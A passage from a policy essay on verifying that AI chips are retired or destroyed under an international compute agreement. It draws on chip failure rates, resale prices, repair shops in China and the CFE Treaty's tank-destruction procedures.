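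The few figures on actual chip failures vary widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies roughly 30 per cent failed each year.

In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia model launched in 2017, that data centres had discarded. They ran language models on them for a year and recorded 58 incidents. Fifty needed only a reset, and the other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The result shows that an old chip that passes a test may have years left. It doesn't show what share of retired chips still work, because the team had tested the GPUs beforehand and thrown out the bad ones.

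Annual failure rates of under 1 per cent and about 30 per cent are both on record, so inspectors would have little basis for disputing a declared rate of 5 per cent without examining the chips.

### Why owners retire chips that still work

A data centre with a fixed power supply can earn several times as much per kilowatt from new chips as from old ones, according to *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Once an old chip's electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for, its owner has no commercial reason to run it, even if it still works.

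People disagree about how soon this happens. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that physical stress and obsolescence make chips' useful lives much shorter than companies assume in their accounts. Cao and colleagues say chips are usually in service for about three years, roughly the length of the warranty. But according to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. Both companies have an interest in long service lives, because spreading a chip's cost over more years raises their reported profits.

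Financial accounts are almost irrelevant to counting chips, because a company can depreciate a chip to zero and go on using it every day. Officials should therefore never accept a financial write-off as evidence that a chip has been retired. The accounts matter more for company finances, where the investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

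Many retired chips end up on the second-hand market, where prices fall quickly. By March 2026, V100s that had cost $10,000 new were selling in bulk for about $60. A 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. Cao and colleagues estimate that their whole cluster, including servers and network equipment, would now cost $22,000 to build.

At 16-bit precision, those 128 V100s have about 1 per cent more computing power than 16 H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft. Their owner would therefore have to declare them, although Scher and colleagues expected a cluster at that threshold to cost about $500,000. The V100s are expensive to run. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at Chinese electricity prices, they used about 7 cents' worth of power per million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about a fifth of a cent for H100s. That would put off most businesses, but a government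 with a secret project might not care. V100s can also be used to train models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

### Repairing restricted chips in China

In July 2025, about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and A100s, that the United States had banned from export to the country. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes two of these companies, both in Shenzhen. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. The other said it could repair up to 200 a month. At those rates, the two would repair up to 8,400 chips a year.

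Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a chip that fails under its three-year warranty. It can't legally do this for restricted chips in China, so owners there have a strong reason to keep broken ones and get them fixed. One repair firm charged between $1,400 and $2,800 per chip, less than a tenth of the price of a new H100. Industry sources said a GPU generally runs two to five years before it needs repair.

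These numbers come from anonymous businesses that sell repairs, and they don't show how many repairs succeed. But the technical claim is plausible. According to Tom's Hardware, workshops can replace fans and small components on the board. A cracked die can't be repaired, but such failures are relatively rare. An owner may therefore truthfully report a chip as broken even though it would work again after a $2,000 repair.

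Repairs also help a hidden stock last longer. In the earlier example, 100,000 hidden H100s fell to 59,000 after five years because a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year. If workshops could repair half of the chips that failed, about 77,000 would be left.

### What inspectors would have to certify

Inspectors have to identify a chip before they certify that it is gone. A working chip can report its serial number and sign a challenge with its private key, but a broken one may be unable to do either, so inspectors would have to rely on markings. The serial number should be on the processor's package and match the register. A sticker is not enough, because smugglers have allegedly moved stickers from real servers to dummies.

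The inspectors also have to confirm that the chip is genuine, because an owner could keep an H100 and hand over something cheaper with a copied number. A used H100 sold for about $18,500 in March 2026, so swapping in a $60 V100 would be very profitable. An X-ray could expose the swap, because the two chips have different numbers of memory stacks around the processor. Measuring the processor's area wouldn't, since Cao and colleagues list both at 815 square millimetres.

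Next, someone has to destroy the processor itself. Crushing the circuit board is not enough, because an owner could remove the GPU package first, let inspectors watch the empty board go into a shredder, and mount the processor on another board later. Tom's Hardware thinks the Chinese workshops can probably solder a GPU package onto a board. The memory should be shredded too, since it is scarce and the draft bans unauthorised salvage.

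The technical body would record the serial number, chip model, date, method and witnesses, and should keep this record permanently. If a chip with the same number later turned up for sale, investigators would know that either the certificate or the number was false, and whom to ask.

#### How countries destroyed tanks under the CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, required members to get rid of tanks, artillery and other weapons above agreed limits. According to an American *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the reduction rules, each weapon a country presented for reduction had to include specified parts, so a country couldn't get credit for an empty hull. Under an equivalent rule for chips, a board without its processor and memory wouldn't count as scrapped.

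The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments* set out the permitted methods. To destroy a tank by severing, for example, workers removed the equipment that operated its weapons and then cut the tank up. The country could do as it liked with parts that the protocol didn't list. The MIRI draft is stricter, and probably has to be, because repair workshops need spare parts.

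The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that countries could not refuse inspections of reductions, which had no quota, but could refuse challenge inspections and had to accept only a limited number of them. The rule for reductions is a good model for chips, because a state that has chosen when and where to destroy its own equipment has little excuse for keeping witnesses out.

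CFE members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons in a little over three years. The state in the example would retire as many chips every year. Chips are quicker to shred than tanks but much easier to fake, so checking that they are genuine would take longer than destroying them. Inspectors could match every serial number and X-ray a random sample. If 1 per cent of a batch were fakes, a sample of about 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

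### Resale and storage as alternatives to destruction

Destroying weapons under the CFE Treaty was expensive. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH reports that Germany's reductions cost more than 100 million marks, even though Germany met a substantial part of its obligation by selling weapons or giving them to NATO allies. Chip owners would also want the option of selling chips or giving them away instead of destroying them. In March 2026 a used A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory sold for about $5,800, so shredding 50,000 working ones would waste $290 million. It would also deprive universities and small companies of cheap hardware.

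The MIRI draft would let some of this trade continue. An owner could transfer a complete working chip with the technical body's approval, and the chip would appear in the buyer's entry. Anonymous bulk sales would have to stop. Repairers would be affected more than resellers, because they would need permission to take parts from dead chips.

Owners could also put retired chips into monitored storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to operate, so chips stacked on a table are obviously not running. Inspectors could seal the room, install a camera and return occasionally to check serial numbers. The owner could still sell or repair the chips with approval.

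The drawback is that the store keeps growing. After five years, the state in the example would have 250,000 retired chips in it. If the state left the agreement, it could take them all back, including at least 25,000 that were usable or repairable. Baker suggests requiring a period of storage before destruction, so that chips are unusable or obsolete by the time anyone could divert them. The V100 cluster is a strong reason to doubt that a few years would be enough, because its chips could still run a 70-billion-parameter model after their price had fallen by more than 99 per cent.

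Storage is probably enough for a register that enforces export controls, which mainly concern newer chips. Under a treaty that caps training for decades, it would be safer to store chips only temporarily, until inspectors have checked each batch and the owner has either transferred it to an approved buyer or destroyed it.
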